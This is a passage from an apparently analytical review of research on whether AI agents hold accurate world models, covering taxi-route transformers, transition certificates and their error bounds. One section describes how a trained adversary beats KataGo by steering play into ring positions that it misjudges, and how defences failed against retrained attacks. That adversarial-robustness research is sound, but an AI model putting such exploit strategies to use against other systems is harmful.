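GPT-4o's selection clearly helped on familiar tasks. On new tasks, a random selection did almost as well, which is surprising if success depends on a few steps that must be identified. The 30% share is a limit the researchers set for GPT-4o, not a finding about the tasks. They report that it selected only slightly more steps when allowed a larger share, but this reflects GPT-4o's judgement of what is critical, and 30% is more than "a few".

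In another test, they let the untrained model take over from the expert just after each critical step. Its success rate rose from 54.8% to 76.4% in one environment and from 18% to 44% in another. They conclude that the model can manage the non-critical steps on its own. However, a model that takes over partway through a task also has less left to do. Without a comparison in which the model takes over after ordinary steps, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the critical steps.

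*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes causal attribution as an increasingly coherent field that studies both where failures begin and how they spread. The spread of failures matters for the question of concentration because an early error may cause harm only when a later agent relies on it. If the later agent could have caught the error, both steps contributed to the failure, but a dataset with one label per run can record only one of them.

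A direct test would repair each step of a failed run in turn, continue the run several times from each repair, and record how much the success rate improves. With ten continuations per step, explaining a single failed 50-step run would take 500 partial runs. The test also requires an environment that can return to any earlier step, so after an irreversible mistake in the real world, researchers could run it only on a copy of the environment.

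## What it means for an agent to understand a state

Even a complete list of critical states would not tell a developer whether the agent understands them. "Understand" can refer to what the agent does in a state, to what it predicts there, or to what goes on inside it:

- *Competent action*: on goals that depend on the state, the agent succeeds about as often as the best policy.
- *Correct prediction*: the agent's choices imply accurate estimates of what each action will lead to.
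- *A working representation*: something inside the agent stands for the relevant facts about the state, and the agent uses it to choose.

These often go together, but an agent can have any one of them without the next.

### Action, prediction and representation

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives an extreme example of competent action without correct prediction. In its version of Connect Four, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if the chosen column has room. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The program doesn't track how full each column is, so it can make illegal moves, but only once a column has filled up.

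An agent's choices can also imply correct predictions when it has no working representation. Suppose an engineer stores the right answer to every ten-push probe goal about the hatch in a table: turn right for cut-offs up to seven and left from eight upwards. An agent that looks up its bets in this table answers like one that knows the hatch works 76% of the time. But the table doesn't contain that number, and the agent uses the table only for these bets, so it might pick either when it has to choose between the hatch and the door.

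A researcher can tell the two kinds of agent apart by changing something inside them. If an agent stores the hatch's reliability as a number and plans with it, lowering the number from 0.76 to 0.10 should change both its bets and its route. In the agent with the table, the researcher would have to change every answer separately, and the route would stay the same. Theorem 1 infers a world model from an agent's choices, so it can't show that the agent uses one.

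An agent may also predict correctly and plan badly. A chess beginner who knows the rules can predict the exact board position after any move but will still lose to a good player. In the maze, an agent that knows every transition probability but plans only two steps ahead won't fetch a key ten steps away. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that where an agent performs badly, they can't tell whether its planning or its world model is at fault.

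Some researchers have doubted that intelligent behaviour needs representations. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. An agent that looks at the door each time it arrives doesn't have to remember whether the door is locked. Relying on observation works less well for critical states, because the agent can't observe the result of an irreversible step before taking it.

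The agent's intended use determines how much understanding a developer needs to show it has. Competent action may be enough if the agent will face only situations the developer has tested. If the gripper might wear out or a new route might open, the developer also needs to know what the agent predicts and whether it acts on its predictions.

### Taxi models with good directions and poor maps

Vafa and colleagues showed how little a successful model can know about a larger environment. They turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of compass directions and trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the models saw only each trip's start, destination and turns.

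The researchers trained three models, each on a different set of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy" shortest paths), and random walks. All three models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination. For the model trained on shortest paths, 97% of the routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then forced the models to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a randomly chosen legal one. They closed no streets and ensured that a valid route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

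| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% chance per step | 75% chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The three models look equally good without detours. When each step has a 10% chance of a detour, the models trained on shortest paths almost always fail, while the one trained on random walks is unaffected.

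Another of their tests compares two routes to the same intersection that have the same final destination. The same directions are valid after either route, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

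In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues proposed testing what a model learns easily. Their *inductive bias probe* repeatedly fits a trained model to small artificial datasets and compares the functions the model learns with those of a candidate world model. For example, if a model trained on planetary orbits has picked up Newton's laws, it should tend to learn functions that obey them.

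In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) instead examined the internal activity of the taxi models, and they disagree with the original diagnosis of the random-walk model. They found a distinct pattern of activity for nearly every intersection, and from these patterns they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

They also found strong evidence that the model uses the patterns to choose its moves. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another intersection that was also one move from the destination, but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the move that would have been right from the inserted intersection. It chose that move in only 8% of trials when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection, and never when they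 made no edit.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's errors to how it represents its location on the map. The model represents thousands of intersections with patterns that overlap, because it packs them into a small part of its internal activity. When the model is on a long route and still far from the destination, which hardly ever happened in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The model can then mistake that intersection for another and make a turn that is legal only at the other one. Many such mistakes are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

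When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a harder version of the detour test, which forces the turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of those routes still failed, so the weak signal doesn't explain all the failures.

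Beckmann and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the test with two routes to the same intersection. They examined 146 such pairs of routes. In every pair, the model's internal activity correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes, but the model had failed the test on 94 of the pairs. They attribute these failures to the difficulty of the complete routes, which again took the model into unfamiliar situations.

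The original diagnosis holds up much better for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy version. Vafa and colleagues read the correct intersection from the shortest-path model in 91% of examples, but that figure is an average over steps of taxi routes, so busy intersections dominate it, while the 12.7% counts every intersection once. The two teams also used different methods, which may explain much of the gap.

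The taxi models therefore failed similar tests for different reasons. The shortest-path models lacked an accurate map, while the random-walk model had one but sometimes lost track of its location. A developer who saw only the failed detours couldn't tell which problem to fix.

Choosing a good route also takes more than a map. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model has what they call a goal compass, which tracks the direction of its destination. When they disabled the compass, the model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. Two smaller models trained on random walks passed about 78% of the harder detour tests, compared with 63% for the large one, although their maps were no better overall. These worlds are small and their streets are fully predictable, so the results may not apply to agents in more complex environments.

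### Superhuman Go programs that misjudge a position

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years, but a weak opponent can still beat them by steering the game into a particular kind of position.

Wang and colleagues discovered this by training a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. This adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), amateur players easily beat such adversaries, which win only by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. In the most effective attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones around an enemy group and treats the ring as safe when its opponent can capture all of it.

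Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix this weakness:

- KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training. The updated program reliably beat the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender, and it won 81% of games when the defender searched a moderate amount.
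- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the type of network was to blame. The same kind of attack beat the new program too.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play is partly responsible, because a program has little incentive to explore such positions when its opponent reasons the same way.

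An agent can know every one-step transition and still misunderstand a state. The rules of Go determine the board after each move, and KataGo applies them when it searches ahead, so testing its one-step predictions would reveal no errors. But it can misjudge whether a group of stones will survive, which depends on many moves by both players.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring-shaped groups, a feature that amateurs learn easily. But their evidence consists mainly of games, and the taxi models show that a model can choose wrongly even when it has the relevant representation. KataGo might represent rings but not use that representation in critical positions.

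### What a failure implies about the agent's world model

An agent may fail because its world model is wrong, or because it plans badly with a good one. Suppose an observer assumes that the agent plans well, and looks for a world model that would make its choices sensible. Theorem 3.3 of Lu and colleagues gives a lower bound on how far such a model must be from the truth.

Let the agent's failure rate exceed γ on some goal of depth n. Suppose that, if the observer's model were correct, its failure rate on the same goal would be at most δ, where δ is smaller than γ. The model's error Δ must then satisfy:

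Δ > (γ − δ) × (the highest probability of success) / ((2 − δ) × n)

For example, if γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9, and the goal has a depth of 10, Δ must be more than 0.36/19, or about 0.019.

Here Δ is the largest error in the model's predictions across all states and actions. It is measured as the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the true and modelled probabilities of any set of next states. If every sub-goal concerns the present or the next step, a goal of depth n ends within n steps, so errors of at most Δ per step can change the probability of success by at most nΔ.

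In the example, the agent's true success rate is below 0.45. If Δ were 0.01, its success rate under the model would be below 0.55, and the best policy's would be at least 0.80. The agent's failure rate relative to the best policy would still be above 0.31, so it could not look competent under the model. At Δ = 0.019, these bounds become about 0.64 and 0.71, and the failure rate can be as low as 0.1.

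The theorem doesn't show where the model is wrong, and the minimum error is small, falling to 0.0019 at a depth of 100. The error in a single transition probability can be even smaller, because the total may be spread over many possible next states.

Lu and colleagues also claim more than they prove. They state in their theorem that one can always construct a model that makes the failing agent look competent. But in their proof, in Appendix E, they assume such a model and derive the minimum error. They then describe a model that differs from the truth for only one action in one state, without showing that the agent would look competent under it.

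For some goals, no such model exists. If the goal is "turn left now" and the agent turns right, it fails no matter what the transition probabilities are.

The proof also leaves out goals that use "eventually", including Lu and colleagues' own probe goals. Suppose the hatch opens on one push in 1,000, and a model assigns this a probability of zero. The model is off by only 0.001, but an agent that keeps pushing will eventually get through in reality and never will in the model. The probability of achieving the goal "eventually be in the far room", which has a depth of one, therefore differs by 1, not by at most 0.001.

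If we infer a failing agent's beliefs from its behaviour and assume that it is competent, we will attribute false beliefs to it, even if its real problem is poor planning. Lu and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs outside information about the true probabilities.

An agent's observed behaviour can be a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere, even if the agent does plan with a world model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the agent plans this way and derives bounds on what it might do in an environment where nobody has observed it. The paper describes these bounds as a theoretical limit on what behavioural data alone can predict.

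The maze shows why there must be some limit. The agent that estimates its chance of keeping hold of the key at 0.80 fetches the key, and so does one with the correct estimate of 0.95. Suppose an engineer then oils the hatch, raising its reliability to 0.90, and both agents learn this. The agent with the correct estimate still fetches the key, but the other switches to the hatch. Their earlier choices between the two routes did not indicate that they would later differ.

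### When a good average does require knowledge

Nayebi proves that an agent with a low average failure rate on suitable prediction tasks must keep track of the facts that those predictions depend on, even if it sometimes acts randomly and can't observe the full state. So we can learn a lot about what an agent knows from a good average on such tasks, though the taxi and Go results might suggest otherwise.

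In each of these tasks, the agent bets on whether an event will follow a given sequence of actions, such as whether the door will open after a push. The environment then carries out the actions, whatever the bet, so the agent doesn't have to plan.

Suppose the door opens with probability 0.9. A bet on "yes" wins with probability 0.9 and a bet on "no" with probability 0.1. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, it wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8w, so its failure rate is 0.8w/0.9, or 0.89w. In general, if the event's probability is a distance m from one half:

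δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An average failure rate of 0.02 on bets like this one means the agent chooses the worse side at most 2.25% of the time. If the test includes both likely and unlikely events, an agent that always says "yes" can't achieve this. Bets on events with a probability close to one half are much less informative, because choosing the wrong side barely lowers the agent's chance of winning.

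Nayebi uses the same argument to show what an agent must remember. Suppose the door looks the same whether or not it is locked. A push opens it with probability 0.9 if the agent left it unlocked, and 0.1 if the agent locked it. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both. It will then choose the worse side half the time on average, with a failure rate of at least 0.44. An agent that does much better must have some record of whether it locked the door.

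This comes close to proving that the agent has a working representation, since Nayebi assumes that the past influences the agent's choices only through its memory. But the record might be only a single bit that means "locked", so the result doesn't show that the agent has a model of how locks work.

These bets also show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi describes pairs of environments that have the same best bets but different probabilities, for example 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other. An auditor can estimate the probability itself by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and an average failure rate of 0.001, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimates is at most 0.067.

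All these results depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent has an average failure rate of 0.02 over a large set of bets, some of which concern the door and have a 0.9 chance of going one way. The table shows how often the agent could bet on the wrong side at the door.

| Share of bets that concern the door | Highest possible share of wrong bets at the door |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
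| 10% | 22.5% |
| 2% | 100% |

If only 2% of the bets concern the door, the agent could get every one of them wrong. To guarantee that it gets at most 5% of them wrong, its average failure rate over all bets would have to be below 0.09%.

Nayebi accepts this limit and points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. The taxi experiments fit this view. Ordinary trips seldom require a model to recover from a wrong turn, so a model with a poor map can succeed on almost all of them. The detour test does require this recovery, and models that had scored equally on the ordinary test scored differently on it.

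## How to certify an agent's knowledge of a single transition

If an agent's success reveals only the knowledge that its tasks require, an auditor who wants to check one transition needs tasks that depend only on that transition. Lu and colleagues show how to build such tasks and use the agent's choices to produce a *transition certificate*, a finding that the probability implied by those choices is close to the true one. They describe the method in their lay summary as a practical way to map where an agent can be trusted.

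The auditor has to know the transition's true probability in advance. This value might come from a simulator, logged data or separate measurements. The certificate shows whether the agent also knows this probability.

### Goals that depend on one transition

A goal is *specific* to a transition if its highest achievable success probability depends on that transition's probability, P, and no other transition's. The earlier goal of picking up the key at the first attempt is an example.

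This definition is too permissive on its own. For example, "walk to the corner" counts as specific to the hatch because the best policy always achieves it, whatever the value of P. An agent could have a failure rate of 0 on any number of such goals without knowing anything about the hatch.

Lu and colleagues therefore use a fixed family of probe goals in which the agent's choice does depend on P. The auditor picks a number of trials, m, and sets one goal for each whole number r from 0 to m − 1:

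- turn left now, then push the hatch m times and get through exactly r times; or
- turn right now, then push the hatch m times and get through exactly r + 1 times.

As in the earlier probe goals, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and each goal has a depth of 2m + 1.

The two bets differ by a single success, which makes them easy to compare:

(chance of exactly r + 1 successes) / (chance of exactly r successes) = (m − r)/(r + 1) × P/(1 − P)

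This ratio is above 1 when P is above (r + 1)/(m + 1). The m goals therefore correspond to m evenly spaced marks between 0 and 1, and each turn shows whether the agent places P above or below a mark.

### Nine bets on the hatch

Suppose the hatch has rusted, so a push now works with probability 0.62, and the auditor chooses nine trials. The marks are at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The table shows the four goals closest to the true value.

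| r | Chance of exactly r successes | Chance of exactly r + 1 successes | Better first turn | Limit on P if δ = 0 | Limit on P if δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.241 | right | at least 0.5 | at least 0.474 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.262 | right | at least 0.6 | at least 0.574 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.183 | left | at most 0.7 | at most 0.722 |
| 7 | 0.183 | 0.075 | left | at most 0.8 | at most 0.816 |

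An ideal agent turns right for every r up to 5 and left from 6 onwards. The first value of r at which it turns left is the switching point, k. Here k = 6, which is also the most likely number of successes. (The bets that Richens and colleagues use locate the median instead.)

If the auditor knew that the agent was perfect, these choices would place P between 0.6 and 0.7. The estimate is the midpoint:

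P̂ = (k + 0.5)/(m + 1) = 6.5/10 = 0.65

The true value is 0.62, so the error is 0.03.

An imperfect agent may turn the wrong way when the two bets are almost equally good. To allow for this, the auditor chooses a failure rate δ and widens the limits. Lu and colleagues derive them from the ratio above:

- if the agent turns right at r, P is at least (r + 1)(1 − δ) / (m + 1 − (r + 1)δ);
- if the agent turns left at r, P is at most (r + 1) / (m + 1 − (m − r)δ).

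Their Algorithm 1 starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1. It goes through the m goals in order, gets the agent's first turn on each, and updates a limit whenever that turn gives a tighter one. If the agent switches only once, the final limits come from its last right turn and its first left turn. With δ = 0.1, these are 5.4/9.4 = 0.574 and 7/9.7 = 0.722.

Algorithm 2, a more detailed version of Algorithm 1 in the appendix, sets k one step too low. In this example, it would give an estimate of 0.55, and the error of 0.07 would exceed the 0.05 that the theorem below allows for a perfect agent.

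Algorithm 2 also includes only one order of successes and failures for each bet, although six successes in nine pushes can occur in 84 orders and seven in 36. This omission removes the factor (m − r)/(r + 1) from the ratio. An ideal agent would then turn right every time, because 0.62 is more than one half, and would never reach a switching point. These look like slips in the pseudocode, since Algorithm 1 and the proof agree.

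### When the auditor issues the certificate

The auditor issues the certificate if the known value of P lies between the final limits and the agent turned left at least once. In the example, 0.62 lies between 0.574 and 0.722, so the ideal agent passes.

The check has a simple interpretation. P lies between the limits exactly when none of the agent's nine bets gives up more than a fraction δ of the better bet's chance of success. The results for three agents that plan perfectly but have different beliefs about the hatch show how this works with δ = 0.1:

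| Agent's belief about P | Switching point | Final limits | Costliest bet | Certificate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 6 | 0.574 to 0.722 | gives up nothing | issued | 0.65 |
| 0.58 | 5 | 0.474 to 0.625 | gives up 8% | issued | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 0.677 to 0.816 | gives up 30% | refused | none |

The agent that believes the probability is 0.58 bets on five successes when six are slightly more likely. This makes its chance of winning 8% lower than with the better bet, which is allowed at δ = 0.1 but would not be at δ = 0.05. The agent that believes the probability is 0.75 bets on seven successes instead of six, and its chance falls by far more than δ = 0.1 allows.

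The method also detects erratic agents. Suppose an agent makes the ideal bet everywhere except at r = 2, where it turns left, betting on two successes instead of three. Its upper limit drops to 0.323, below its lower limit of 0.574, so no value of P satisfies both. Repeatedly halving the range of r would take only about four questions, but it relies on the agent meeting a guarantee, so Algorithm 1 uses all nine.

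The certification procedure uses only the agent's first turn, so an agent that placed every bet correctly and then never pushed the hatch would pass. Lu and colleagues describe the certificate as confirming that the agent's failure rate on the probe goals is at most δ, but the auditor would also have to let the agent finish the goals to confirm this. Letting it finish wouldn't affect the accuracy of the estimate, which comes entirely from the bets.

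### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

The number of trials must suit the transition. The agent picks up the key successfully with probability 0.95, which is above the highest of the nine marks, 0.9. A perfect agent therefore turns right on all nine goals, so Algorithm 1 finds no switching point and issues no certificate, although the agent has made no mistake. The auditor can avoid this by using at least 20 trials, or by counting drops instead of successful pickups.

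A rare hazard causes the opposite problem. If the door's lock jams one time in 100, an agent that knows this should bet on no jams in nine openings rather than on exactly one jam. An agent that believes the lock never jams should make the same bet. If the second agent turns left whenever it considers both bets impossible, it makes the same nine choices as the first and receives the same certificate. The estimate for both is 0.05, five times the true probability.

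With δ = 0.1, an auditor needs at least 111 trials to detect the agent that ignores jams using the certificate. With δ = 0.05, it takes 105 trials, compared with 72 for the bets that Richens and colleagues use. An auditor should therefore compare the error they can tolerate with the size of the hazard before choosing m.

Algorithm 1 doesn't work if P is exactly 0 or 1. For example, pushing against a solid wall never takes the agent into the far room. Getting through exactly three times and exactly four times are both impossible, so a choice between them reveals nothing.

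For these cases, Lu and colleagues provide Algorithm 3, which uses the older bets on "at most r" and "more than r" successes. If P = 0, "more than r" is impossible, so the auditor refuses the certificate if the agent bets on it even once. If P = 1, "more than r" is certain for every r below m, so the auditor refuses the certificate if the agent bets on "at most r" even once. If the agent makes no such mistake, Algorithm 3 sets the estimate to the known value.

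The reported error is then zero, but only because the auditor supplied the answer. An agent that believes a push against the wall works 7% of the time gives nine failures in a row a probability of 0.93⁹, or 52%, so it bets on "at most r" every time and passes. More trials make the test stricter. With 100 trials, an agent passes only if it believes the push works less than about 0.7% of the time.

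### The error bound

Theorem 3.2 of Lu and colleagues limits the error of the estimate for any transition that passes. For δ below 0.5 and P strictly between 0 and 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The first term comes from the spacing of the marks. Neighbouring marks are 1/(m + 1) apart, so the midpoint between two of them is at most half that distance from the true value. For a perfect agent, δ is 0 and this term is the whole bound, which equals 0.05 with nine trials.

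The second term comes from the mistakes that δ permits. If a perfect agent turns left at r, the odds of success, P/(1 − P), are at most (r + 1)/(m − r). For an imperfect agent, the auditor must divide this limit by 1 − δ. If δ is small, changing the odds by a fraction δ changes the probability by about δP(1 − P). With δ = 0.1, that is 0.025 for an even chance and about 0.005 for the key. The division by 1 − 2δ in both terms makes up for approximations in the proof.

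In the hatch example, with δ = 0.1, the first term is 0.0625 and the second is 0.0295. The bound is therefore 0.092, about three times the ideal agent's actual error of 0.03.

The proof starts from an agent that turns right at k − 1 and left at k. If δ were 0, P would lie between the marks k/(m + 1) and (k + 1)/(m + 1), and the estimate would be halfway between them. Allowing for δ pushes each limit outwards by at most δ/(1 − δ) × q(1 − q), where q is the position of the mark. Write h for half the distance between marks, C for δ/(1 − δ) and ε for the error. Then:

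ε ≤ h + C × q(1 − q)

This bound depends on the mark q, while the theorem needs one that depends on P. The mark is a distance h from the estimate, and the estimate is a distance ε from P, so q and P differ by at most h + ε. Moving a probability x by some amount changes x(1 − x) by no more than that amount. The inequality becomes:

ε ≤ h + C × (P(1 − P) + h + ε)

The error now appears on both sides. Collecting the ε terms and dividing by 1 − C gives the theorem. The division is valid only if C is less than 1, which requires δ to be less than 0.5.

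The restriction on δ therefore comes from how the proof simplifies the result. Algorithm 1's limits are valid for any δ below 1 and are tighter. The table compares these limits with the simplified result for an agent that switches at k = 6, when the hatch's true probability is 0.62.

| δ | Limits from Algorithm 1 | Largest error the limits allow | Bound from Theorem 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 to 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
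| 0.1 | 0.574 to 0.722 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| 0.2 | 0.545 to 0.745 | 0.105 | 0.162 |
| 0.4 | 0.474 to 0.795 | 0.176 | 0.721 |

At δ = 0.4, the theorem gives almost no information, while the limits still confine P to about a third of the range. An auditor who has finished the nine questions should report the limits. Since the auditor knows P, they can also calculate the estimate's exact error by subtraction. The theorem is more useful beforehand, when the auditor is choosing the number of trials and how strict to make δ.

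Lu and colleagues claim that the 1/m part of the bound cannot be improved for small δ. They cite their Theorem 3.3, but it is weak support because it concerns failing agents and its proof doesn't cover the probe goals.

With this family of probe goals, a perfect agent makes the same nine choices whether P is 0.601 or 0.699, so no rule based only on those choices can guarantee an error much below 0.05 in both cases. Other families of goals might allow a smaller error.

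### Comparison with the earlier bound

Lu and colleagues present their bound as a clear improvement on Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues because it falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, but the comparison has two problems.

The first is that n has different meanings in the two formulas. The main text of *World Models in Pieces* calls n the goal depth, but in the algorithms and the proof it is the number of trials, and the goals have a depth of 2n + 1. Putting n = 100 into both formulas compares 100 trials under the new method with about 50 under the old one. In terms of trials, the older bound is:

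|P̂ − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (m(1 − δ)) )

With an equal number of trials, the older bound is about √2 times smaller than in the original comparison. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, it falls from 0.075 to 0.053. The new bound is 0.037, which is still better, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.

The second problem is that the new bound stops improving. Its first term shrinks as the number of trials m grows, but its second term doesn't depend on m. For an even chance and δ = 0.1, the bound cannot fall below 0.031.

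| Trials (P = 0.5, δ = 0.1) | New bound | Older bound |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.094 | 0.176 |
| 50 | 0.044 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| 250 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.017 |

The older bound becomes tighter after about 240 trials. This threshold is about 20 trials at δ = 0.2 and roughly 38,000 at δ = 0.01.

Even that last figure flatters the new bound, because Richens and colleagues also derive an approximate version of theirs for small failure rates:

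error of at most about δ√( πP(1 − P) / (8m) ) + (1/2 + √(2π)) / m

This also falls roughly in proportion to 1/m when δ is very small, and both of its terms shrink towards zero. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and 100 trials, it gives 0.030, the general formula gives 0.050, and Theorem 3.2 gives 0.008. The new bound is the best of the three at 100 trials, but the small-δ version is better after about 1,000.

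The new bound levels off because neighbouring numbers of successes are almost equally likely in a long series of trials, so an agent loses little by betting on the wrong one. Suppose the hatch works half the time, an agent believes it works 52% of the time, and the auditor uses 1,000 trials. At worst, the agent bets on exactly 520 successes instead of exactly 519, which makes it only 7.5% less likely to win. It therefore passes with δ = 0.1, and would pass with any number of trials.

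The same agent does much worse on the older bets. It bets on "more than 519" successes, which has a true probability of about 0.11, instead of "at most 519", which has a probability of about 0.89, and so gives up 88% of the better bet's chance. When there are many trials, a failure rate of 0.1 is therefore a much stricter requirement on the older bets than on the new ones, and the two bounds do not describe equally capable agents.

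A smaller bound doesn't always mean a smaller error. With nine trials and P = 0.62, the older bets also give a switching point of 6 for an ideal agent. After subtracting half a step, the older estimate is 5.5/9 = 0.611, which is closer than 0.65 to the true value of 0.62.

An auditor who knows P could also check the older bets against δ and issue a certificate in the same way. For a critical transition, the auditor can ask both sets of questions and refuse the certificate if the agent fails either.

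## What the transition tests found and what they assume

In the hatch example, we made up the agents' beliefs. Lu and colleagues also tried their method on simulated agents that had learned from experience, first in a small random environment and then in a larger maze.

### Ten agents in a 20-state world

The small environment has 20 states and five actions, like the one Richens and colleagues used. Ten agents each took 4,000 random steps in it. Each agent's world model consisted of the frequencies it had observed, with equal probabilities where it had no data. The agent then planned as well as it could with this model.

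Lu and colleagues picked 100 transitions at random from those with a true probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and tried to certify each one. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Failure rate allowed (δ) | 25 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials | 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 15.8% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 23.2% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 34.2% | 29.2% | 24.7% |
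| 0.15 | 53.5% | 43.8% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

The certified estimates were accurate, with an average error of about 0.003 at 100 trials and δ = 0.01. This figure is the reported error bound of 0.0067 minus the reported gap of 0.0035 between bound and error. The errors for uncertified transitions appear only in a chart, where they stay high regardless of the number of trials.

This contrast is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. The algorithm compares the agent's choices with the true probability and rejects every transition where the two differ by more than a set limit, so the remaining errors have to be small. Lu and colleagues also show that the certified errors shrink at the rate their theorem predicts, but the limits shrink at that rate too.

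The results suggest that the researchers ran a correct version of Algorithm 2, since the mistake in its pseudocode would have produced an average error of about 0.01 here.

They also report that their bound is nearly 15 times closer to the actual error than the older one, with a gap of 0.0035 compared with 0.0531. But with 100 trials, the older bound is at most about 0.050 for any transition, so a gap of 0.0531 is possible only if they entered the goal depth as 100 instead of 201. With the correct depth, their bound is about 10 times closer.

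### Knowledge or luck

The pass rates show something that Lu and colleagues don't discuss. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent tried each one about 40 times on average. For a transition with P = 0.2, a frequency based on 40 tries has a standard error of 0.063. Suppose this sampling noise is the agents' only source of error, so that they know every transition about equally well. They would then pass only when chance left an estimate close to the truth. A rough calculation for 100 trials gives these pass rates:

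| δ | Reported pass rate | Pass rate expected from sampling noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 29.2% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 40.2% | 38% |

The close match suggests that most certificates went to transitions the agent had estimated accurately by chance, rather than to ones it had learned unusually well. These certificates are still correct, because the estimates are accurate. But a second agent with the same amount of experience would probably earn certificates for mostly different transitions, and the first agent could lose some of its certificates with further training. The researchers could check this by comparing which transitions each of their ten agents passed on, but they don't report the overlap.

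### Atari results that conflict with the theorem

Lu and colleagues mention two further tests. They give no figures for the first, a maze of 100 × 100 cells. The second uses an environment with 100 states and five actions, based on an Atari video game, and its results conflict with Theorem 3.2. The table compares the reported average errors with the largest error the theorem allows for any certified transition.

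| Trials | Average error, δ = 0.01 | Largest allowed, δ = 0.01 | Average error, δ = 0.10 | Largest allowed, δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.061 |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.037 |

With 100 trials and δ = 0.01, the average error is 0.053, seven times the limit of 0.0076, so at least one certified transition must exceed the limit. The errors at 100 trials are also too large for the other four values of δ that the researchers tried.

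The errors also grow with the number of trials, even though the limit shrinks. They are larger at δ = 0.01 than at δ = 0.10, even though the stricter test should keep the better estimates, since every transition that passes it would also pass at 0.10.

Lu and colleagues do not explain this. If 100 were the goal depth instead of the number of trials, the limit would still be only about 0.013. The slip in Algorithm 2 would add about 0.01 to the error, which is also too little. The researchers might have certified transitions using rough estimates of P and then measured the errors against better ones. That could explain large errors, but not why they grow with the number of trials. The paper doesn't name the game or describe how it was reduced to 100 states, so readers can't check.

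The theorem rests on a proof, so the conflict doesn't refute it. But unless someone can explain the figures, the Atari test doesn't count as evidence that the method works in a richer environment.

### The key, the door, the pen and the paper

The larger maze is a 25 × 25 grid, or 625 states. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and walls block some moves. It learned from 30,000 random steps, about ten for each combination of cell and action. Lu and colleagues ran their algorithm with 100 trials and δ = 0.1 to see which transitions they could certify.

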